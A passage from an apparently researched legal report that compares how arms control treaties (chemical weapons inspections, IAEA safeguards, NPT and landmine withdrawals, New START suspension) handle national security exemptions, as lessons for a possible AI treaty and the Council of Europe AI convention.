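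| A invokes the exception without believing that it applies | Probably no breach, if the ministry that refuses may also interpret the constitution | Breach, though hard to prove | Breach, unless the panel finds that refusal was necessary anyway |
| A honestly believes that the exception applies, but is mistaken | No breach | No breach, if the belief is plausible | Breach |

The constitutional clause is the closest to an empty promise. A can be wrong or lying about what its officials believe, but an official interpretation exists once the authority announces it, so A can produce one on the day the inspectors arrive. Read's argument therefore works better for the French word "understood" than for the Connally amendment's "determined". The American reservation to the Genocide Convention, which uses the phrase "as interpreted by the United States", is closer to the Connally wording. Naming one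 body to interpret the constitution would improve the clause. If only A's supreme court could do so, A's government would breach the treaty by refusing a visit that the court had allowed, although the other parties would still depend on A's judges.

Under the "considers" clause, A has consented to a limited duty, because a dishonest or implausible refusal would be a breach even if B could never prove it.

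The panel clause meets Lauterpacht's standard, because A can lose even when it sincerely disagrees, but only if the panel can sit without A's agreement. Between 1928 and 1931 the United States concluded nearly thirty arbitration treaties, including one with Switzerland, that required a special agreement and the Senate's consent for each dispute. Lauterpacht thought that a treaty with such a condition created no legal obligation to arbitrate. If A had to approve each panel, it would regain the final say that the clause was meant to remove. The treaty should also specify whether the site stays closed while the panel deliberates, since a company could finish a prohibited training run in the meantime.

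## How weapons treaties handled constitutions and secrets

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, faced State A's problem in practice. They wanted inspectors to have access to any place where a government might be hiding a banned weapon. But private companies own most chemical plants, and military bases hold many secrets unrelated to chemicals. The negotiators wrote limits that accommodated constitutions and protected secrets into the inspection rules, so that the same limits applied to every party. The United States then added further limits domestically.

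### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 parties to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that governments have declared. A party that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection. The United States proposed these inspections in 1984, in a draft treaty that allowed them at any time and place with no right of refusal.

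The final text keeps most of that idea. Any party may request an inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, as Tucker explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment of the treaty's first four years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI agreements could learn from arms control, likewise describes these inspections as ones the inspected state cannot refuse.

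The timetable is in an annex reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. While they wait, the inspectors may film the exits, check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples in a strip around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This gap would matter more in an AI treaty, because a hard drive is easier to smuggle out than drums of nerve agent.

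Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. This is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while still letting inspectors check compliance. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
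- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Under paragraph 41 of the same annex, a party must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations it has on property rights or searches and seizures. It may also take measures under managed access that "are necessary to protect national security". It may not use either provision to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort under paragraph 42 to resolve the suspicion in another way, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

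This is much narrower than a general reservation for the constitution, because it names the kind of constitutional rule that counts and a party that relies on it must still answer the other parties' suspicions. The security provision uses the plain word "necessary", which the International Court of Justice has treated as open to outside judgment. It also covers only measures taken during managed access, so it does not seem to let a party keep inspectors out altogether.

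Managed access suits chemical weapons because inspectors can test whether a listed chemical is present without learning what else the factory makes.

Under article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the articles "shall not be subject to reservations", but a state may make a reservation to an annex if the reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Reservations*). A state might therefore be able to adjust a detail of the inspection procedure, but it cannot reserve against the basic duty in article IX to accept challenge inspections. The annexes have the same legal status as the articles, according to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

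Some governments still expressed unease when they joined. In the United Nations' record of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, China warns against abusing challenge inspections to harm the security of states that have no chemical weapons. Pakistan makes the same point and adds that it "will never allow its sovereignty and national security to be compromised". Neither country claims a right to turn inspectors away, so both statements are probably political declarations, though Pakistan's comes closer to a reservation.

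### What the Senate required in 1997

The US Senate consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, attaching 28 conditions. Supporters and opponents had agreed on these conditions and on dropping five "killer" conditions that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement all 28, and the United States ratified the treaty on 25 April. Many of the conditions concern money, intelligence sharing and reports to Congress, but four bear directly on the constitution and on inspections (U.S. Senate, 1997).

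Condition 1 asserts that the Senate may attach reservations to its consent even though article XXII bans them. The White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997), a message to Congress, certifies that the United States had informed every other party of this claim. The claim is sound as American constitutional law, since nobody can force the Senate to consent without conditions, but it does not make a prohibited reservation valid for the other parties, who agreed to the ban. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate did not use the right it claimed. But in condition 17, the Senate told American negotiators not to accept bans on reservations in future treaties.

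Condition 12 repeats, almost word for word, the American reservation to the Genocide Convention that put the Constitution first. Unlike that reservation, the condition does not appear in the United Nations' record, so it is a statement to the President and not to the other parties. Article XXII would have prohibited it if it had been part of the ratification and had limited duties under the articles.

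The other two conditions concern samples and warrants, and the U.S. Congress later wrote both into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Act also lets the president refuse inspections, a power that is not among the 28 conditions.

| American limit | Senate condition, 1997 | Implementing Act, 1998 | In the United Nations' record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution comes first | 12 | No general equivalent | No |
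| Samples stay in the country | 18 | Section 304(f) | Yes |
| Warrant if the owner does not consent | 28 | Section 305 | No, but the treaty's own text allows for constitutional rules on searches |
| President may refuse an inspection | None | Section 307 | No |

The sample rule forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, to keep chemical analysis from revealing commercial and military secrets. The United States included the rule in its ratification as a condition relating to the verification annex. It is therefore effectively a reservation, though it is not called one, and article XXII can permit reservations of this kind. The United Nations' record lists no objection to it.

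The reservation's compatibility with the convention's object and purpose is less certain. It is probably valid, since inspectors can still take samples and it restricts only where they are tested. But another party may have less confidence in a result from a laboratory on the suspect's own territory, and if every party had the same rule, no sample could leave a suspected violator's country. The other parties could at least study the reservation and object to it.

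### Warrants for foreign inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches, and treaty inspectors enter private property with the government's help. Under section 305 of the Act, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government needs a warrant, and the type depends on the inspection.

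For a routine visit, the government applies for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. It submits a sworn statement that the treaty covers the site, that the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedure and that the visit stays within certain limits. For many kinds of plant, one of those limits is one routine inspection per site per year. If the statement is in order, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, so the rule hardly restricts the treaty.

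A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause. The government must give the judge the requesting state's evidence and any other evidence that someone has violated the Act. The treaty does not make probable cause a condition of a challenge inspection, so a judge might find the evidence insufficient even though the OPCW had let the request go ahead. For example, a state whose suspicion comes from a spy may prefer to reveal very little.

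The judge normally hears only the government's side, so the procedure could fit within the treaty's 108 hours. If the judge refused, the United States could rely on paragraph 41, which allows for constitutional rules on searches. It would then have to provide alternatives under paragraph 42, such as company records or interviews, and the inspectors could still sample the air and soil outside the fence. The other parties would get less than they wanted, but they had agreed to that possibility in the treaty.

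A warrant also helps the inspectors, because once the Act authorises an inspection, anyone who wilfully refuses entry or obstructs it breaks American law. State A needed this kind of arrangement, which gives the government a lawful way to carry out the treaty even when an owner objects.

Other parts of the Act show how wary Congress was of foreign inspectors. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, and staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are barred from doing so. The Act also bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel and research data "unless required by the Convention".

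### The President's power to refuse

Section 307 has no such proviso. It opens with the phrase "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". It then lets the President refuse an inspection of any site in the country if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. This threshold is far lower than the treaty's "necessary", and the President alone decides whether the facts meet it.

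The provision entered the bill in the Judiciary Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Supporters of the treaty let the bill advance, hoping to change the provision later, but Congress put the bill unaltered into a huge spending act in October 1998. The power is still in the U.S. Code.

Section 307 is legally a domestic statute, not a reservation. The United States had ratified eighteen months earlier, and it never presented the power to refuse inspections to the other parties as a condition of its consent. A statement claiming that power in 1997 would have conflicted with article XXII, because it would have qualified the duty in article IX to accept challenge inspections. Section 307 still works somewhat like a reservation, because Congress gave the President the same power by statute and the other parties had no formal occasion to object, but the statute cannot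 reduce what the United States owes them.

Inside the United States, a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so American courts would be unlikely to stop a president who used the power. The other parties could still answer that domestic law does not excuse a failure to perform the treaty. If the President refused a challenge inspection that the Executive Council had allowed, the United States would be in breach.

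Whether the Act itself already breaches the treaty is more debatable. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected while the bill was before Congress that its language "directly contradicts" the American duty to accept challenge inspections. A state has also arguably not carried out a treaty properly if its implementing law authorises officials to violate it. But the Act says only that the President "may" refuse an inspection, so every president can comply with both the Act and the treaty. The better view is that section 307 is a domestic power that does not itself breach the treaty, although its main use would.

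Defenders of the power cite its purpose. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a means of protecting national security and commercial information, and Tucker reports that Clinton administration officials played down its likely effect. The opening words of section 307 slightly support this defense by suggesting that a president should not use the power to shelter chemical weapons. But a president could sincerely support eliminating chemical weapons and still refuse a visit to a base that holds other secrets. The treaty addresses that problem through managed access.

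Some refusals under section 307 would be lawful, such as turning away a routine visit that exceeded the treaty's annual limits, but the United States could refuse those visits without a security exemption. Since managed access already protects secrets, section 307 has little use except to block inspections that the treaty requires.

The political defence is stronger. According to Tucker, the administration accepted the legislation in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The alternative might have been a treaty without the United States, or one with no inspections. Wasil and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection system and under which a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying that treaty over concerns about proprietary information. An inspection treaty with a dubious American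 refusal power is probably better than a treaty with no inspections.

No president appears ever to have used the power, mainly because no party appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence that presidents have shown restraint. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

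Congress might not learn of a refusal from the annual inspection report that the Act requires. The President must list the number of inspections, the inspectors barred and any disruption of inspections in other countries, but does not have to list inspections that the United States itself denied.

The Senate expected more from other governments. Condition 13 obliges the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently if there is persuasive information that another party's violation threatens American national security. Condition 10 requires yearly reports on compliance, including any steps towards such inspections. The government was still producing these reports 25 years later, including the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022).

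### Imitation and erosion

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, critics called the refusal power and the sample rule "treaty-breaking" sections and feared that other countries would use them as an excuse. Tucker also criticised a third exemption, which sharply limits the number of American plants subject to declaration and routine inspection, but he considered the refusal power the most damaging of the three. In 2001 he wrote that India and Russia had begun to copy the American provisions.

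Section 4 of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act also lets the central government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it "considers" the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. The American power covers any facility, while India's covers only these production facilities. But they are the facilities most important to the treaty, and economic interests are a much broader ground for denial than security.

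India's Act also forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The United Nations' record contains no Indian reservation on this, so India cannot claim the limited international protection that the United States obtained by disclosing its rule. If the OPCW were entitled to send a sample abroad and India refused, India could cite only its own law in its defense.

Congress was unlikely to repeal the president's power to refuse a challenge inspection, so Tucker suggested that President George W. Bush pledge not to use it while in office. The United States could then request a challenge inspection in another country with less risk that its government would claim the same right to refuse.

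Managed access caused more trouble in the early years than outright refusal. Tucker describes American officials who drew a plant's boundary so narrowly and restricted movement within it so tightly that inspectors could not verify that banned chemicals were absent. The inspected companies were generally more willing to compromise than the officials escorting the inspectors. In other countries, procedures let the government copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks and computers before the inspectors left, although the treaty protects inspection records. Several governments, including China, India, Iran and Russia, also argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it may request a challenge inspection. Tucker reads the treaty as making consultation an alternative to a challenge inspection rather than a precondition for one.

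Each of these practices could pass for a reasonable precaution, which makes them harder to challenge than refusing inspectors entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that deals with inspected companies, says it aims to demonstrate American compliance while "maximizing the protection of confidential business information". An agency can pursue both aims, but the second gives it a reason to show inspectors as little as it can. The treaty requires the greatest degree of access, but someone has to insist on it. European governments insisted on compliance with a related duty in 1999. The United States was years late in declaring its chemical plants, so European industry bore most of the inspections, and the Europeans refused to accept more until the United States complied.

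### The nuclear exclusion that the other side accepted

The United States took a different approach with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) requires these inspections of every party except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States.

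Countries such as West Germany and Japan had worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their commercial secrets while American companies escaped inspection. In response, the United States voluntarily offered to open its civilian nuclear sites to inspectors. Its agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980 and excluded sites associated with activities of direct national security significance.

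After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. The United States signed its version in 1998, and it entered into force in 2009. The American text follows the model closely but adds an exclusion for cases where the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places and information associated with them. A separate provision allows managed access to protect such activities at sites that inspectors visit. As with chemical weapons, Congress passed an implementing law that requires a warrant if the owner of a site does not consent.

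Legally, this is a scope exclusion. It is written into the agreement that the IAEA's governing board approved and its Director General signed, so it does not depend on a later statute or a statement attached to the ratification. If an American official correctly tells inspectors that a laboratory falls within the exclusion, the United States has not breached the agreement.

The exclusion is still broad, and the American government holds that the decision to invoke it is its own. Arguably, the IAEA has accepted an arrangement whose limits only the United States can see. That would be a serious defect if the inspections were meant to discover whether the United States was building nuclear weapons, but it is known to have them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to prove otherwise. The IAEA gave up access to which it had no prior right, and gained some access to civilian sites.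 The exclusion does take away some of the equality that the voluntary offer was meant to demonstrate.

The same exclusion in Japan's protocol would defeat its purpose. Japan has promised not to make nuclear weapons, and any secret programme to make them would have direct national security significance, so the exclusion would keep inspectors out of the places they most need to see. The protocols of states without nuclear weapons therefore provide for managed access but contain no such exclusion.

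### Disclosure, agreement and the treaty's target

A security exemption can thus be almost harmless in one treaty and destructive in another, depending partly on when the other parties learn of it. The IAEA could read the American exclusion before it signed, and other governments could read the sample rule when the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those governments learned of section 307 from an American statute, after the United States had become a party.

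A limit binds the other parties only if it was disclosed and they agreed to it. The IAEA agreed by signing the protocol, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed by adopting paragraph 41. Congress published section 307 without the other parties' agreement, so it has no effect on the treaty. The sample rule has weaker support because the other parties stayed silent after a reservation rather than negotiating a clause.

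Section 307 would not have been a good provision even if the negotiators had written it into the convention for every party. It would then have been lawful, but a government hiding nerve gas at an army base could have refused an inspection on security grounds without breaking any rule on access. Because the convention controls a military activity, a general exemption for military secrets covers the places where a violation is most likely. The American nuclear exclusion avoids this problem because it protects an activity that the United States never promised to give up.

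## Leaving or suspending a treaty compared with staying and claiming an exemption

Section 307 lets an American president refuse a chemical weapons inspection without the United States giving up any of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state can also leave the convention on 90 days' notice, but it then loses its rights along with its duties. Some governments have sought a middle option by announcing that they were suspending a treaty while remaining parties to it.

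### The supreme-interests clause

Many arms control treaties have much the same exit clause, modelled on one in a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to this clause. Under article X, which Joyner (2012) quotes, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and identify the events. The 1963 treaty required a party to notify only the other parties, without having to give reasons.

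The word "decides" leaves the judgment to the departing state, much as "it considers necessary" does in a security exception. But a state that uses a security exception to refuse one inspection remains a party, while a state that withdraws loses the benefit of the other parties' promises. It must also keep performing the treaty during the notice period, so State A would have to keep admitting inspectors for three months. In that time the other parties can negotiate, prepare sanctions or look more closely at what A is doing. They can also challenge A's stated reasons if these are unrelated to the treaty's subject matter, as a quarrel over fishing rights would be. Draft AI treaties also set exit terms, and the Council of Europe's AI convention allows a party to leave on three months' notice.

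### North Korea's one-day notice

According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, North Korea's departure from the NPT in 2003 was the first use of a withdrawal clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. North Korea had first given notice in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors asked to see sites it did not want to show them. It suspended that notice just before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. North Korea argued that it had already served almost all of its notice in 1993, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* explains.

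This argument is weak. Under the Vienna Convention a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but the convention has no procedure for suspending a notice and reviving it a decade later. North Korea also had new reasons in 2003. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that in 1993 it complained of an American military exercise with South Korea and of biased IAEA inspectors. In 2003 it complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that the 1993 complaints ever met the conditions of the withdrawal clause. The fear of an attack was a more serious reason, but the other parties had one day to consider it, whereas a fresh notice would have given them until 10 April 2003.

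Most or all of the Security Council's permanent members apparently thought North Korea's reasons for leaving the NPT were inadequate, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Council did very little in response, and the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* argues that this inaction sent a dangerous message to other states thinking of leaving. The parties never agreed on whether North Korea had left. Ford describes how officials at NPT conferences kept its name plate behind the chair's desk, rather than display or discard it, to avoid implying that they had settled the question. By May 2026, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. That month, during another NPT conference, its UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind it (AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026)).

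### When a state may suspend a treaty

A state that wants to suspend a treaty without the other parties' agreement usually needs one of the grounds in the Vienna Convention. The most tempting ground for a government in a security crisis is article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that this plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

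Under article 72, a valid suspension releases the states concerned from performing the treaty towards each other while the suspension lasts, but they must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. If the suspension is invalid, the suspending state still has all its obligations and breaches the treaty by not performing them.

### Russia and New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550 and let each inspect the other's bases. Both paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, citing a clause that allowed a "temporary exemption" from inspection. The United States called this use of the clause invalid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In February 2023 Russia's foreign ministry rejected that complaint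 and demanded that the United States first abandon its "hostile policy". Later that month President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

Hostility alone is not a ground for suspending a treaty. Russia could have left New START on three months' notice under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports that Russia instead said it would respect the treaty's central limits while refusing inspections. This suited Russia because the limits still applied to American missiles. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, and the State Department concluded that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit.

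President Biden called Russia's suspension of New START "a big mistake", and Bugos (2023), in *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*, reports that other governments called it reckless and irresponsible. The US Department of State responded formally on 1 June, declaring the suspension "legally invalid" and Russia still bound by the treaty (*U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023)). The treaty therefore still bound the United States too, so the department described its own refusals as countermeasures, which are breaches that international law permits to bring another state back into compliance. It stopped sending Russia information about US missiles and launches, and described these steps as proportionate and reversible (European Pravda's *US freezes cooperation with Russia under nuclear arms treaty, which Moscow suspended* (2023)). The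 United States withheld its twice-yearly data update but kept to the central limits, according to APA's *US* (2023), a news agency report.

Neither side backed down before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The suspension still probably did less damage than a withdrawal, which would have ended the caps in 2023. The Russian promise that the United States had for those three years had some value, even though the United States could only partly check it.

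### Six states and the ban on landmines

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines forbids their use "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Under article 20, a party may leave if it gives six months' notice and fully explains its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

Five states near Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty by giving notice of withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the official treaty record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. Estonia explained in its notice that its security had deteriorated since it joined (United Nations, 2025). In its notice,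 Poland condemned the aggressive conduct of Russia and Belarus (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), these are the most departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine could not leave this way, because it was at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it had decided to suspend the convention from 17 July. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the whole notice, a single sentence that cites the Vienna Convention in general and gives no reasons.

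Two lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, give the reasoning for the suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They concede that war alone cannot be a fundamental change of circumstances for a treaty about weapons of war. But the bill's explanatory note also cited the collapse of the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 document in which Russia and others gave Ukraine security assurances, and what it described as Russia's intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The lawyers point out that Ukraine cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while Russian forces and their allies used mines freely. Ukraine asked the other parties in 2016 and 2018 to address this imbalance but, according to the lawyers, got no response. They add that Ukraine chose suspension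 over withdrawal because it wants to resume compliance once the threat has passed.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict when it joined, even if not this one, and had accepted the ban in all of them. Article 20 makes this reply very strong. The negotiators decided that a party at war that wanted to leave the convention must wait, and that rule would be almost useless if the party could suspend its duties overnight for the same reason. The war has made the duty not to use mines far more burdensome, but has not transformed that duty. Ukraine's good record may even count against it. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose a plea of changed circumstances through its own conduct, and Ukraine continued destroying mines for years after Russia first broke its assurances in 2014.

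Human Rights Watch is less convincing on article 73, under which the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. The article may prevent Ukraine from relying on article 62, but it does not forbid suspension, because it leaves the effect of war on treaties to other rules of international law.

Ichikawa (2025), president of the treaty's next meeting, expressed "deep concern" on 31 July but promised only to clarify the legal situation (*Statement by the 22MSP President*). Several governments went further in the autumn, around the end of the Vienna Convention's three-month period for objections. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the official record of the December meeting, lists objections sent to the UN by Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia, and one that Ireland sent directly to Ukraine.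 Switzerland argued that the convention makes no provision for suspension and that a withdrawal takes effect only after any armed conflict has ended (Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention*).

The December meeting affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage further. By contrast, it noted the five withdrawals "with regret" as an exercise of national sovereignty under article 20. All five departing states attended the meeting, but Ukraine, which had chosen to remain a party, did not, according to Transcend Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*.

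The other parties' answer has not changed Ukraine's position. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), delivered in June, cites indications that Ukraine was making and using anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine still regarded the convention as suspended in December 2026. No court can settle the matter without Ukraine's consent.

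### Derogation under the European Convention on Human Rights

Some treaties let a party set aside certain duties during an emergency, which is called derogation. The best-known model is article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It lets a state derogate "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires and without breaking the state's other international obligations. The state can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, and it may depart from the right to life only for deaths caused by lawful acts of war. It must tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what measures it has taken and why, and when they have ended.

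The European Court of Human Rights reviews derogations under article 15 of the convention. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that there was an emergency, although no other party to the convention had derogated over the same threat. But it found the detentions disproportionate, because British suspects who posed a similar danger remained free. The trade panels, by contrast, decided for themselves whether there was an emergency and largely let the state judge whether its measures were necessary. Review by the Court can be slow. By the time of the judgment, Britain had already ended the detentions, in 2005, after its own highest court ruled against them.

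The UN covenant on civil and political rights has a similar procedure, which Ukraine has used throughout the war. One month after its notice on mines, Ukraine sent the UN a notice of derogation that referred to earlier ones from February 2022 onwards (United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), a separate document with the same title). Nobody disputes that the covenant lets states derogate in wartime. The mine convention has no such option, understandably, since a ban on a weapon would achieve little if parties at war could still use the weapon.

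### What each route does to the other parties

The table compares these routes with a security exception of the kind State A might use to turn inspectors away.

| | What partners learn | When they learn it | Do their own duties end? | What the state still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | That the state is leaving and, under many clauses, why | Months before it stops performing | Yes, towards the state that left; the remaining parties stay bound to each other | Everything until the exit takes effect, then only its other international obligations and liability for earlier breaches |
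| Suspension, as Russia and Ukraine practised it | That the state has stopped performing, with or without reasons | At about the time it stops, or later | Not if the suspension is invalid, though some may take countermeasures | Everything, if the suspension is invalid |
| Derogation under article 15 | Which measures the state has taken and why | Usually soon after they begin | No | The protected core, and whatever the emergency does not require it to set aside |
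| Security exception | Perhaps only that it refuses this visit | When inspectors ask | No, though they may use the same exception | Every duty the exception does not cover |

The argument for leaving a treaty is that membership then shows which states accept its obligations. Since February 2026, it has been clear that the mine ban does not bind Poland, and Poland no longer has a vote on how it applies to others. Ukraine still counts as a party, but other governments cannot rely on it to comply. According to a director at Norwegian People's Aid, if those governments had accepted Ukraine's suspension, they would have opened "a back door" out of wartime obligations (Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*). Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) describes the five withdrawals as "harmful, albeit lawful".

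Not everyone accepts that leaving a treaty openly is much better than staying and claiming an exemption. The UN human rights office objected that states seriously undermine humanitarian law when they join its treaties in peacetime and leave them in war or on new security grounds (OHCHR (2025)). Requiring six months' notice does not answer this objection, because a ban on mines protects few people if a government can leave it whenever it wants to use them.

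A state that claims an exemption also remains answerable to the other parties. Ukraine must still clear its minefields, and the December meeting welcomed its updated plan for doing so. The same meeting could call on Ukraine to destroy its remaining stockpile, which it should have done years earlier. The parties cannot make such demands of Poland, and MAG, a mine clearance charity, could only ask the Baltic states to respect the convention's norms voluntarily. North Korea's long pause between its two notices had a similar benefit. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, IAEA inspectors monitored its frozen plutonium plants until it expelled them in December 2002, a few weeks before it left the NPT. The inspectors did not have the full access that the treaty required, and North Korea was meanwhile secretly pursuing uranium enrichment.

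An exemption with reasons, limits and an end date is usually better for the other parties than an honest exit, because they keep some access and can press for more. They gain less from an open-ended suspension like Russia's, which left them bound by the treaty with little ability to check compliance. Exit is most dangerous when the treaty exists to contain a threat to everyone, because the departing state may then openly do what the treaty forbade.

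Some treaty duties can be made to continue after a state withdraws. IAEA inspections under the NPT normally end when a state leaves the treaty, so a government could import reactors as a member, then withdraw and use them for weapons. A 2009 Security Council resolution urged exporting states to sell nuclear equipment only on condition that inspections continue permanently, but Ford notes that it does not oblige them to.

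## What the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, exempts most of what intelligence agencies and armed forces do with AI, so few governments would need to leave it to protect their security. A party can leave at three months' notice and, unlike a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not have to give a reason.

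The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It deals with problems such as discrimination by algorithms, unlawful surveillance and interference in elections. Parties must protect privacy and equality, assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and give people a way to complain. The convention does not address catastrophic risk as such, limit the training of powerful models or provide for inspectors. But its negotiators had to settle how to handle reservations and national security, so it is good evidence of what governments will accept in an AI treaty.

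The convention does not yet bind anyone as a party. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed the EU and twenty states as signatories in October 2026. The states included the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other signatory appears to have done so by early December. The convention enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Until they ratify, the signatory states have only a duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

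### One permitted reservation

Article 34 allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. Article 33 lets a federation accept the convention's duties only as far as they fit its principles for dividing power between the central government and its states or provinces. The convention still applies to the central government, which must recommend the relevant provisions to the states or provinces and encourage them to act.

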